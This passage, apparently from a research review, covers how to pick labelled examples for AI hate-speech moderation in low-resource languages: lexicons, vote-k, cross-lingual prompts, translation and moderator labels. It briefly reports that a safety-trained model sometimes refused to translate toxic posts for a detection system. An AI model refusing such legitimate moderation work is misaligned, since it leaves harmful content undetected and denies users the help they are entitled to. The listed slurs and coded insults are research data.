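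| | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributors | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Slurs | 11 | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| Group names | 4 | 3 | 7 | 29 |
| Neutral words | 30 | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| Terms of more than one type | 0 | 24 | 1 | 20 |
| Total given in the paper | 45 | 50 | 50 | 116 |

(In three of the columns, the types add up to slightly less than the total.)

An outsider would miss some entries. The Indian list includes the English word "peaceful", which some people use as a slur for Muslims. Nearly half of the German terms have more than one type, often because a word is an insult in some posts and harmless in others.

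To test whether the lexicon helps choose training posts, Maronikolakis and colleagues compared it with random choice:

1. They drew 64 hateful and 64 neutral tweets from an existing labelled dataset.
2. They took every tweet among the 128 that contained a slur or group name from the lexicon.
3. They added random tweets from the rest until the set had 32, 64 or 96.

In one German draw, the lexicon sets contained 12 slurs and 10 group names, while a random set of 64 contained 3 slurs and 4 group names. The team repeated the procedure with three draws per language, but only in German and Hindi. The study does not show whether Kenya's list, by far the longest, would have helped there.

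The researchers used the tweets to train a model rather than to prompt one. They trained it with SetFit, the method that beat the weaker prompted models in AfriHate. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022) explains that SetFit's sentence encoder learns from pairs of labelled posts. *K* posts give *K*(*K* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 64 posts yield 2,016 pairs, which is how the method learns so much from a small set.

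SetFit can do very well on easy tasks. According to *Few-shot Multimodal Multitask Multilingual Learning* (2023), eight labelled customer reviews per class made it competitive with a large encoder fine-tuned on 3,000. Hate speech turned out to be much harder. These are macro-F1 scores out of 100 on Multilingual HateCheck, with the standard deviation over the three draws:

| Training set | German | Hindi |
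| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 random | 51 (± 3.6) | 47 (± 2.5) |
| 64 with the lexicon | 54 (± 1.8) | 50 (± 5.4) |
| 96 random | 53 (± 4.7) | 46 (± 3.2) |
| 96 with the lexicon | 55 (± 1.0) | 52 (± 1.1) |
| All 128 | 53 (± 2.1) | 44 (± 5.6) |

The lexicon sets score higher each time, but with three draws the standard error of each difference is between 2.0 and 3.4 points. Only the six-point gain in Hindi with 96 tweets is clearly larger than chance variation. The scores are also very low. About 70% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so labeling each one by coin toss would score about 48.

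The paper's table of later gains implies that, with 32 German tweets, choosing by lexicon led to a lower score than choosing at random (42 against 49). A set that small chosen with the lexicon consists mostly of tweets with slurs and group names, and most of them are probably hateful. SetFit may have learned to flag nearly every sentence, since a model that flagged all of them would score 41.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it kept the classes balanced. Maronikolakis and colleagues added 32 tweets to each training set, either chosen at random or made up of 16 with a slur and 16 with a group name. The tweets chosen for these terms gave the higher score in 12 of 14 comparisons and tied in the other two, with an average advantage of about 2.5 points. The 14 training sets overlap, so this is less conclusive than 14 separate tests would be.

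The 96 tweets chosen with the lexicon beat all 128, even though the 128 contain the same slurs, probably because the lexicon also screens out bad examples. One of the tweets it left out contained only an account name but was labeled "hateful". Others were sarcastic remarks about political parties that nobody could judge without context. In German, a separate classifier trained on the rest of the dataset scored 0.61 on the lexicon tweets and 0.51 on all 128.

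### From SetFit to a prompt

Prompting probably would not produce gains of the same size. SetFit learns from all the labelled posts, while a prompt with ten fixed examples cannot cover 116 Kenyan terms. The lexicon is more likely to help when a search such as BM25 picks examples for each new post, because a pool built with the lexicon will more often contain a match for a local nickname.

The pool also needs harmless posts that contain these terms. Maronikolakis and colleagues examined the ten words that most influenced an earlier classifier for each country. Group names made up five of the ten in India, four in Germany and three in Kenya. If every post in the pool that names a group is hateful, the pool would encourage the same mistake in a prompted model, much as the missing lookalikes may have done on Bluesky.

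### Vote-k: choosing posts before anyone labels them

A lexicon can only find posts that contain known terms. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, choose posts by their embeddings, without any list of words. Their method, vote-k, looks for posts that resemble many others but not each other. With a budget of 100 labels, it works like this:

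1. A sentence encoder turns every unlabelled text into an embedding.
2. Each text votes for its 150 nearest neighbours, and the text with the most votes goes to the annotators.
3. Votes from texts that already have a chosen neighbour shrink to a tenth of their value, and to a hundredth if they have two. The method then picks the next winner, until it has ten.
4. A language model, with the ten labelled texts in its prompt, predicts the output for all the others. The probability of each prediction serves as a measure of confidence.
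5. The method sorts the remaining texts by confidence into 100 equal groups and drops the ten most confident groups. From each of the other 90 it takes the text with the most votes.

Suppose an insult about traders from the hills gets votes from 40 posts, and a near-copy of it gets votes from 38 of the same posts. An insult about a religious minority gets votes from 15 other posts. The insult about traders is chosen first. The near-copy's 38 votes then count for only a tenth as much, or 3.8, so the insult about the religious minority is chosen next with 15, and the annotators label it instead of the near-copy.

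Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten English datasets, mostly with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and chose prompt examples from the labelled texts by similarity. Vote-k beat random choice by an average of 5.2 points with 100 labelled texts and 5.8 points with 18, all of which fitted into the prompt. On six of the ten datasets, 18 texts chosen by vote-k gave better results than 100 chosen at random.

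The test closest to moderation used toxic comments in English. With 100 labels, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. When the test comments concerned different demographic groups from those in the labelled pool, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 76.7%. The second result is encouraging because a team will rarely have examples about every group that people attack. But accuracy can rise just because a model flags fewer comments, and the paper reports no other measure for this test.

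The gains depend on how examples are chosen from the pool for the prompt. When the researchers drew them at random from the 100 labelled texts, vote-k was 1.0 point better than random labelling on film reviews and 8.2 points worse on a dialogue task. They suggest that similarity search protects the model from outliers in a varied pool. This doesn't explain the gain with 18 labels, where no similarity search was used. Perhaps a varied set works well as a whole, but a random handful from it loses the variety.

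Vote-k did not help when the team fine-tuned encoders on the chosen texts, which fits the results of Hakimi and colleagues. Advice from fine-tuning research may therefore be a poor guide to choosing prompt examples. Vote-k's advantage in prompting also shrinks as models get larger. On one multiple-choice task it was 7.5 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 2.6 for GPT-3, so current models might gain less.

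Vote-k has two further weaknesses for moderation in a low-resource language. It favors posts that resemble many others, and on a real platform nearly all of those are harmless, so it would use most of the labeling budget on harmless posts. A team could avoid this by first collecting candidates with a lexicon and then running vote-k on them. Vote-k also relies on an encoder to measure similarity, and if the encoder can barely compare Hausa sentences, like the one in Basoz and colleagues' tests, the votes will mean very little.

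The language model's part in the procedure is optional. One version skips steps 4 and 5 and chooses every text by votes. It scored within 1.2 points of the full method on three tasks and ran more than ten times faster.

### "Aboki" and the limits of agreement

Twitter's search tool supported only two of the 15 languages in AfriHate, so Muhammad and colleagues relied mainly on keywords and locations to find posts. For some languages they needed more keywords, so social media influencers asked their followers to submit abusive terms through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

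Most of the Hausa tweets in a first trial were neutral, and many keywords meant different things in different places. For example, *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A lexicon that lists it as a slur would fill the pool of posts to label with friendly greetings. An annotator from the south might also label some of those greetings as abusive, and would be right about how the word is used there.

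In eight languages, the team therefore asked native speakers to pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labelling began. Three or four people then labelled each tweet. Their agreement ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The measure is a version of kappa:

κ = (*P* − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

where *P* is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label and 1/3 is the agreement expected by chance with three labels. A score of 0.46 means that two annotators agreed 64% of the time, and 0.81 means 87%.

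High agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a language is easier to moderate. Agreement averaged about 0.73 in the languages where people had first picked out likely violations and about 0.58 in the others. Muhammad and colleagues think this extra step raised agreement in Hausa and isiZulu, probably because people pick the clearest cases. A pool collected this way has reliable labels but may contain few borderline posts, which are the most important ones to show a model.

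Annotators disagree most around those limits. In HateXplain, an English dataset with the labels hateful, offensive and normal, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or offensive. A model has to make the same distinction when it moderates for a platform that bans hate but allows rudeness.

More specific questions can reduce the disagreement. When Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall judgement, agreement in a pilot was only 0.18. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, measured with a slightly different coefficient. Annotators still disagreed more about the second question than the first.

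A short note from the annotator may also help. *Verb-ICL* (2026) combined varied examples with written feedback on the model's errors, and results improved on six datasets. Its tasks required outputs with several linked parts rather than moderation decisions, and the feedback explained conventions that examples alone did not convey. The two meanings of *aboki* are a convention of this kind, because labelling a northern greeting OK doesn't show how the word is used in the south, whereas a one-sentence note can explain both meanings.

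### One wrong label among ten

Even a small prompt is likely to contain a wrong label. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 of their comments, and the expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3%. If ten random comments go into a prompt, the chance that the expert would reject at least one label is 1 − 0.883¹⁰, or 71%. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the labels on which the crowd had been unanimous, so choosing all ten from these comments lowers the chance to 31%.

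The random-label experiments of Min and colleagues suggest that one wrong label should hardly matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested smaller shares of random labels on film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about 60% of the labels were random. With two possible labels, half of the random ones are right by chance, so this means about three wrong labels in ten. But the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers were already clearly worse at 20% random labels, or one wrong label in ten. A moderation system that uses those probabilities to send uncertain posts to a human could therefore suffer before its accuracy changes.

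Film reviews are an easy case because models can already recognise a positive review. The Bayesian account predicts more damage when the wrong label is on a borderline post. In the earlier worked example, the post about the football team, correctly labelled OK, lowered the probability of flagging a new personal insult from 0.66 to 0.26. If an annotator labels the same post HATE by mistake, the probability rises to 0.86 instead. One correct and one wrong borderline example of equal strength cancel out, and the probability returns to 0.66. A prompt with ten examples may have only two near the limits of the rule, so a single labelling error can cancel their combined effect.

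How many decisions a wrong label affects depends on how the examples are selected. In a fixed prompt, it affects every decision, but a native speaker can check all ten examples in a few minutes. With similarity selection, a mislabelled post affects only decisions about posts that resemble it, but these are the cases for which it seemed most relevant, and someone has to check the whole pool to find it.

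Some researchers have deliberately used disputed posts as examples because they expected these to show a model where people differ. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on English hate speech and abuse. They ranked posts by the entropy of their labels, which is highest when annotators split evenly. They then compared the most disputed posts with those most similar to the post being classified, and with a mixture of the two. The choice of examples noticeably changed the results, but few-shot prompts often failed to reproduce the range of human opinion.

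A post can be close to the limits of a rule without being disputed. For example, everyone may agree that "Only an idiot would support this team" is rude but allowed. Part of a small budget is well spent on having several native speakers label borderline posts and discuss the ones they disagree on. Only the posts they settle should go into the prompt. If the speakers can't settle a post because its meaning varies by region, no single label will be right everywhere, and the written rule should explain the difference instead.

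## Examples from other languages and translation

A team with only a few dozen labelled posts in its own language has few examples to choose from. It can fill the prompt with English examples, borrow examples from a related language, or translate its posts into English and judge the translations. Some of the evidence on these options comes from prompting, where each prompt contains a handful of borrowed posts. The rest comes from fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of borrowed posts and may not apply to prompting.

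### English examples for Spanish posts

Tanwar, Borthakur and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual LLMs are Better Cross-lingual In-context Learners with Alignment*, tested prompts whose examples are in one language and whose new post is in another. Such a prompt, with invented posts, looks like this:

```
Post: Hill people all lie. Don't rent to them.
Label: hateful

Post: The new bus timetable is useless.
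Label: harmless

In Spanish, hateful means odioso and harmless means inofensivo.

Publicación: La gente de la costa no debería tener tiendas aquí.
Etiqueta:
```

The sentence before the Spanish post translates the labels, because the model has to answer in Spanish. Tanwar and colleagues tried random examples and similar ones, each with and without this sentence. A multilingual encoder measured the similarity. The model was XGLM, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, and the posts came from a dataset on hate against immigrants and women. These are the macro-F1 scores:

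| Prompt examples | English examples, Spanish posts | Spanish examples, English posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.435 | 0.274 |
| Similar | 0.493 | 0.284 |
| Random, labels translated | 0.499 | 0.269 |
| Similar, labels translated | 0.542 | 0.269 |

For Spanish posts, similarity selection and the label sentence each added about 6 points, and together they added 11. Even the best prompt was barely better than random guessing, which would score about 0.50. For English posts, none of the prompts worked. XGLM probably gave every English post the same label, since a label that fits 37% of the posts would produce its score of 0.269.

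The method did much better on product reviews, where it raised the score for Spanish reviews with English examples from 0.761 to 0.891. Some of the benefit came just from mentioning the answer words. In one test, the label sentence wrongly translated "good" as the Spanish word for "bad". The score for Spanish reviews, averaged over all the example languages, still rose from 0.731 to 0.787, more than half the gain from the correct sentence. In Japanese, the false sentence gave only a fifth of the gain.

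Two of the published errors show how examples from another language can mislead the model. In the first, a Spanish post contained strong swearing but was not hate speech. The search returned four English posts with similar insults, all labelled hateful, and the model flagged the Spanish post too. The prompt included no harmless post with similar language, which is also a likely cause of the over-flagging on Bluesky. In the second, an English tweet demanded the deportation of "them all". The Spanish examples were about personal insults and did not cover hostility to migrants, and the model labelled the tweet as not hateful.

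### Low-resource languages

Spanish is an easy case for testing whether examples in English work for another language. In *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung (2024) covered 25 low-resource languages of Africa, the Americas and Indonesia, but none of their tasks was moderation. They used three examples per prompt with XGLM and BLOOM, a multilingual model of similar size from 2022.

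The cleanest comparison is on sorting news by topic in nine African languages, because the English and local examples come from the same collection. These are averages of the published scores for each language, in F1 weighted by class size:

| What the model saw | XGLM | BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 39.7 | 53.6 |
| Random English examples | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| Random local examples | 51.9 | 56.2 |
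| Similar English examples | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| Similar local examples | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| Text translated into English, no examples | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| Text translated into English, similar English examples | 71.4 | 74.7 |

With random selection, English examples worked as well as examples in the same language as the text. This may be because random examples mainly show the model the task and the possible labels, which they can do in any language. Similarity selection added 11 to 13 points when the pool was in the same language as the text, but only 1 to 3 points when it was in English. The difference was larger for XGLM in Hausa, where similarity selection raised the score from 37.9 to 61.4 with Hausa examples and lowered it from 38.0 to 37.1 with English ones.

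One likely reason is that the encoder was less reliable for low-resource languages, both within and across languages. A search within one language can still match shared words, but Hausa and English share few. News stories about the same event also share names and usually a topic, so local similarity may help less with posts. Still, the result suggests that carefully searching a large English pool for examples may work little better than drawing them at random.

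Results on the other tasks were weaker. In six Indonesian languages, the task was to classify texts as positive, negative or neutral, which is closer to moderation. Similar English examples raised the average score by less than a point with either model. In ten languages of the Americas, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Without examples, BLOOM scored about 16.7 in every case and XGLM did in most, which is the score for always giving the same answer when three labels are equally common. Examples raised this to around 32, but random guessing would score 33, so the apparent gain of 15 points only means that the models had stopped repeating one answer.

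Here, translating the labels instead of keeping them in English lowered XGLM's average on African news from 56.8 to 27.4. Across all the tests, the label sentence raised scores by around 5 points in about 12% of cases and lowered them by about 20 points in the rest. Tanwar and colleagues had found the opposite with the same model, so the prompts or datasets must explain some of the difference. The later study is more relevant to low-resource languages. Asking for *kasuwanci* instead of "business" does not improve results from a model with little Hausa ability. English labels are the safer choice.

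### Hints about the language instead of the task

To help the model understand a new text, Cahyawijaya and colleagues also searched a collection of translated sentences for similar ones and added each to the prompt with its English translation. Nobody has to label these pairs. They raised the score by about 10 points in 56% of tests and lowered it by about 5 in the rest. The pairs made little difference when the prompt already had English examples.

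*It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in 20 languages. When a model had almost no knowledge of the language, translation hints without labelled examples often worked better than few-shot prompting. Labelled examples and fine-tuning worked best when the model already had some knowledge of the language. This matches the earlier prediction that examples help when a model lacks the rule, but not when it lacks the language. Translation hints are less suited to moderation because collections of translated sentences contain little slang and few insults.

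### Fine-tuning on borrowed posts

Ghorbanpour and colleagues, who ran the eight-language prompting test described earlier, also built a way to borrow posts for training. Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, start with a few labelled posts in the target language and search a pool of 265,671 labelled posts from 14 datasets. About 67% of the pool is in English and 17% in Turkish. The procedure is:

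1. A multilingual encoder computes embeddings for the pool and for the labelled posts in the target language.
2. For each of the target-language posts, a search finds the pool posts at the smallest straight-line distance. It skips all pool posts in the target language, to simulate a language with no other data.
3. The method removes exact duplicates and keeps searching until it has a set number of posts, such as 200.
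4. The retrieved posts and the local ones together become the training set for XLM-T, the encoder in their earlier comparison.

The search ignores labels. It also runs only once, with local training posts as its queries, unlike similarity selection for a prompt.

The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the eight languages. The last column shows results for Röttger and colleagues' method of training on English posts first. It reports the best result from three English datasets, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

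| Local labelled posts | Local posts only | With 200 retrieved | With 2,000 retrieved | 20,000 English posts first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49.8 | 60.4 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| 500 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| 2,000 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 71.2 |

Borrowing examples from other languages helps a team with 20 labels a great deal, but helps a team with 200 only a little. With 20 local posts and 2,000 retrieved ones, the encoder did better than with 50 local posts alone. Using 200 retrieved posts also nearly matched using 20,000 English ones, so retrieval saves a lot of training.

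It is less clear that similarity caused the gain, because neither rival method adds 200 random posts from the same pool. Class balance may explain part of it. With 20 Hindi posts alone, the encoder was again no better than one that never flags anything. The pool is 37% hateful, so almost any 200 posts from it would have trained the encoder to use the hateful label sometimes.

In the four languages tested in most detail, average scores peaked at about 2,000 retrieved posts, then slowly fell as more borrowed data was added. Edman and colleagues saw a related problem after fine-tuning a model on English posts alone. In other languages, the model still classified almost all harmless test sentences correctly, so its lower scores came from missing hateful ones.

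A prompt could draw its examples from the same pool, with the new post as the query, and would then need no local labels. However, fine-tuning on 2,000 posts can still work when a few hundred are poor matches, while a prompt with ten examples is much more sensitive to each one. The Hausa result above suggests that poor matches would be common.

### Does a related language work better than English?

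When Ghorbanpour and colleagues searched their multilingual pool, the language pairings were often plausible, with Italian posts retrieved for Spanish and Turkish ones for Arabic. Yet restricting the pool to English posts made little difference. With 2,000 retrieved posts, the full pool scored higher than the English-only pool by 0.9 points in Spanish, 0.7 in French and 0.5 in Portuguese, and lower by 0.9 in Hindi. Since English makes up two-thirds of the full pool, this is a weak test of what related languages can add.

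Bokaei and colleagues tested the question directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one language at a time and ran each of the 14 resulting models on every language. Most training sets were about half hateful, with up to 4,500 hateful posts. Here are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score when trained on the test language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
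| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

A model trained only on Urdu posts did as well on Hindi as one trained on 4,171 Hindi posts. Models trained on Chinese and Bengali posts did no better than guessing on Arabic and German, where random guesses would score about 50 because the tests were roughly balanced.

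To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how similar the languages were in grammar and other structural features, then correlated this similarity with the 182 cross-language scores. The rank correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.35 for overlap in the years when the posts were written and a weak −0.19 for difference in dataset size. Linguistic similarity is therefore the best predictor measured, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. For example, transfer between Persian and Indonesian worked very well in one direction, even though they belong to different language families. Persian had only 2,060 training posts of its own, which made its local model easier to match.

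Training on a group of languages that transfer well to each other worked better than training on one language. The paper's text reports an average gain of 5.6 points, but the scores in its table give 2.9. The smaller figure is more credible because two Gemma models gained 2.4 and 2.1 points. Combining all 14 languages lowered scores for the smaller ones. Persian fell from 80 to 64 and Malay from 78 to 62, even though the training data included posts in those languages. Giving every language equal weight recovered only 1 to 3 of the lost points.

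Experiments with prompts suggest the opposite. Cahyawijaya and colleagues replaced English examples with Indonesian ones for six languages related to Indonesian, and the English examples usually gave better results. They also changed the language of the instructions, so the examples may not explain the difference. They cite an earlier experiment in which examples from a random mixture of languages beat examples from similar or neighbouring ones.

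These findings are compatible if the two methods depend on different things. Thousands of Urdu posts can teach a model vocabulary and themes that also appear in Hindi. Ten prompt examples are too few to do this, so it matters more that the model interprets them correctly, which models usually do best in English. Related-language examples might still work better for insults or targets that two neighbouring countries share but English speakers do not. A team could use them for those cases and English examples for the rest.

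### Translating the post first

In the African news test, the best results came from translating the text into English and adding similar English examples. This helps because both the model and the encoder then work in English. The gain was largest for languages in which the model had the least training text. XGLM's training text had no Amharic, and its Amharic score rose from 60.8 with similar local examples to 81.4 with translation. The training text did include some Swahili, and translation lowered the Swahili score from 73.1 to 67.1. For Aymara and Quechua, the translations were poor and the scores stayed close to chance.

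The broadest test of translation for moderation is *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), which compared classifiers on original and translated posts in 17 languages. Most of the comparisons used trained classifiers, and the paper reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best original-text classifier that had not been trained on similar posts. Where a classifier had been trained on data from the same source as the test posts, translation did better in only 3 of 7.

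Picking the best combination on the test posts favours translation, which had more combinations to choose from. But when the same multilingual classifier was used on both versions, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. AUC also doesn't determine the threshold for flagging, and a team needs some local labels to choose one.

Translation helped less for languages with less text online, the ones the method is meant to help, because translation quality was lower. Asking a language model to classify the translated text also worked worse than using an ordinary classifier in 6 of 7 low-resource languages. This is a reason for caution about prompting, although the models date from 2025 or earlier.

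Safety training also made Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refuse to translate toxic posts. A system that discards the refused posts misses content it is meant to detect. Further training on translation reduced the refusals, but it could worsen detection in low-resource languages. Using a dedicated translation program is one way to avoid the refusals.

Hossain, Roy and Das (2025), in *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, translated 1,000 comments from Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Chinese and Russian, and included three translated comments from different languages as examples in the prompt. The scores are unusable because they imply that none of the three models labelled any harmless comments correctly, which points to a scoring error. CodeLlama, for example, caught 353 of 500 hateful comments, but its accuracy was 35.3%, or 353 of all 1,000.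 A smaller comparison may still be informative because it concerns only hateful comments. On 200 Bengali comments, CodeLlama caught between 62% and 66% of the hateful ones whether Google Translate, GPT-3.5 or a larger CodeLlama had translated them.

### What translation loses

Machine translation tends to soften insults. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate on tweets in Urdu, Spanish and English and then examined the errors. A very strong Urdu insult and its Spanish counterpart both became "jerk", and "¡Qué mierda de gente!", roughly "What shitty people!", became "What bad people!". The classifiers then missed the hostility. Mixed Urdu and English also caused errors. In "Yeh banda totally kutta hai" ("This guy is totally a dog"), a model treated "kutta" ("dog") as neutral, although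 it is a serious insult in Urdu.

The study's scores are harder to use. It reports an F1 of 0.81 for Urdu and 0.88 for the three languages together, but its language models were trained on the entire dataset, which would include the test tweets. It also has no comparison with untranslated tweets. The number of test tweets suggests that the "Urdu" and "English" tests both contain the whole collection, translated into each language where needed. If so, GPT-3.5 scored 0.87 on the English version and 0.75 on the Urdu one, and Qwen2.5 scored 0.86 and 0.81. That would support judging posts in English, although both models had probably been trained on the test labels.

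Coded terms are a bigger problem than swearing because a correct translation can hide them. Translating *aboki* as "friend", for example, removes the insult from a post written in southern Nigeria. Translation can also lose tone, for instance by making a sarcastic compliment seem sincere.

A prompt can limit these losses by including both the original post and its English translation, with a native speaker's note on any term that appears in a local lexicon. The model can then use the translation to follow the grammar and the note to understand the insult. This uses more tokens, and none of the experiments above tested it.

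When a translator softens a new post, the model can miss hate. Translating the examples instead can lead to over-flagging. Suppose the team keeps new posts in Urdu and translates English examples into Urdu. If the translator softens an insult in an example, the prompt contains a mild remark labelled HATE, which could make the model flag mild remarks. A native speaker can correct the wording of the translated examples and remove any whose label no longer fits.

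### Taboo words and local targets

The main objection to borrowing examples from other languages is that hate speech depends on local words and targets. According to Bokaei and colleagues, Nozza (2021) found that taboo and colloquial expressions specific to a language often fail to transfer when a model has seen no examples in that language.

Examples from Bokaei and colleagues support her. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that wished death on a "filthy race", though the languages have little in common. A model trained on Spanish caught openly abusive Chinese posts about feminists, but missed one that blamed a historical emperor's ruin on the family of a woman he loved. A model trained on Korean did better on such posts. A model trained on Urdu missed sarcasm in Bengali that a model trained on Bengali caught. These are selected examples that the researchers read by hand,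 so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

The high scores partly reflect what the datasets contain, so they do not refute the objection. The Urdu posts are full of explicit slurs and religious abuse, which vary little and are easy to learn. Transfer will look excellent on a test set made mostly of similar abuse, but not on a platform where people have learned to avoid obvious slurs. Before relying on examples borrowed from another language, a team should score explicit and covert posts separately, even if it has only 50 of each.

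English examples can show a model that the rule covers attacks on groups but allows ordinary rudeness. The few local examples are better used for what English cannot supply, such as a nickname for a clan, shown in one hateful post and one harmless one. Ghorbanpour and colleagues' results show that a small local set and a larger set from other languages work well together in fine-tuning, at least when the local set has fewer than about 200 posts. It is still only a reasonable guess that the same mixture works in prompts.

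## Interviews and platform records: where examples would come from in practice

Platforms hold most of the posts that would make good local examples, along with their moderators' decisions on those posts. Two interview studies from 2025 describe why outsiders rarely get this material and why a platform's decisions may be unreliable as labels.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who detect harmful content or build language tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of north-west Africa) and Quechua, a group of Indigenous Andean languages. Twelve worked at universities and four in safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared the same languages for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. They interviewed moderators,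 company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Elswah worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

### Who can get the posts

Company staff told Shahid and colleagues that they could easily get users' posts at work. Academics mostly couldn't, since Meta, X and Reddit have blocked scrapers, programs that copy posts from web pages, and restricted the official ways of downloading posts. Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study public posts. TikTok offered its research access only in the United States and Europe, which excludes most people who study Swahili or Quechua where those languages are spoken. A TikTok employee said that companies had become more guarded after ChatGPT came out because they were competing to build their own language models.

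Old posts cannot replace new ones as examples because hateful language changes. A professor in Tanzania recalled that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007 election with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), but that by the 2022 election they were using a line from a popular song, *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"). A pool of examples from 2008 would contain no match for the later posts. Because the song was popular, a good pool would also need harmless posts that quote it. The professor did not have access to either the old or the new posts.

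Some researchers therefore collect posts by hand, run community surveys or ask people to donate WhatsApp messages. The resulting datasets are inconsistent and small, often too small to train a model. They can still supply prompt examples, but examples from sources that define hate differently could have contradictory labels.

Labelling is slow even when people are willing. A lecturer in Peru said that Quechua speakers label posts for the team as volunteers. The team can't hurry them, so it labels only part of the data, and even that takes months. Small companies told Shahid and colleagues that large platforms wanted their datasets only for free. A Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that Quechua speakers work with it unpaid.

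### The moderators behind a platform's labels

A platform could avoid these problems by taking examples from its moderators' past decisions. Outsourcing firms do much of the moderation in the four languages. Elswah and colleagues found that Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix dominate this work, with Meta and TikTok as clients.

Moderators often judge dialects they don't speak. A Tunisian may review posts from the Gulf. Kenyans do most of the Swahili work because the firms hire locally to avoid visa problems. A few Quechua speakers handle varieties that differ widely. Some moderators of Tamil posts saw only a machine translation into English, and nobody told them the original language. If the translation softened an insult, the moderator may have passed the post. A prompt that paired the original Tamil with that decision would show the model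 a serious insult labelled as acceptable.

Training usually lasts two weeks and relies on Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities. Moderators then review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Over seven hours of reviewing, that is 25 to 36 seconds per item.

These conditions can lead moderators to repeat the same error, which damages a prompt more than scattered errors do. Suppose a search finds five labelled posts containing the same slur. Using invented rates and treating errors as independent, if moderators mislabel 10% of posts at random, at least three of the five labels are wrong less than 1% of the time. If they don't know the slur and miss it in 80% of posts, at least three are wrong 94% of the time. The slur might appear in so few posts that these errors would barely change the platform's overall error rate. Agreement between annotators might not reveal the problem either,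 because two Kenyan moderators can miss the same Tanzanian insult.

Who labels the examples also matters, even when every annotator speaks the language. A researcher on Tamil told Shahid and colleagues that abusers call Muslim women who wear the burka "shuttlecock". Feminist activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment helped the researcher's team label such terms. They also recognised "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern of harassment, but the researcher said that companies' mostly male gig workers would call it harmless. Either label could be right, because the message can be affectionate or threatening depending on who sends it and how often, and an example that contains only the text doesn't include that information.

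### Labels that depend on the country

A label may be correct in only one country. TikTok moderators told Elswah and colleagues that Kenyan users could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanian users could not. A video of a woman in short sleeves was acceptable from Tunisia but not from a Gulf state. A pool of Swahili or Arabic decisions without the country would therefore contain conflicting decisions, and similarity selection might put contradictory examples in the same prompt. Filtering the pool by country before searching it would solve this, if the platform recorded the country with each decision.

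Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply the same rules everywhere, which avoids these contradictions but leaves gaps. Tamil users said that platforms allowed caste-based harassment because American policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators worked with policies written in Spanish and left some harmful posts up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the posts broke no written rule. These decisions followed the policy, so they would pass an audit against it. If they were used as prompt examples, a model would learn to leave the same abuse up.

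JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, relies mainly on human moderators and matches them to content by country as well as by language. Its moderators' decisions might make better Swahili examples than those of a larger platform, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Tools built around English

A system has to recognise the language of a new post before it can pick local examples. Tamil researchers told Shahid and colleagues that language detectors confuse Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text. Researchers on Maghrebi Arabic said that detectors confuse it with Persian and Urdu, which use much the same script. A wrong guess could send a post to the wrong example pool, or to a moderator who can't read it.

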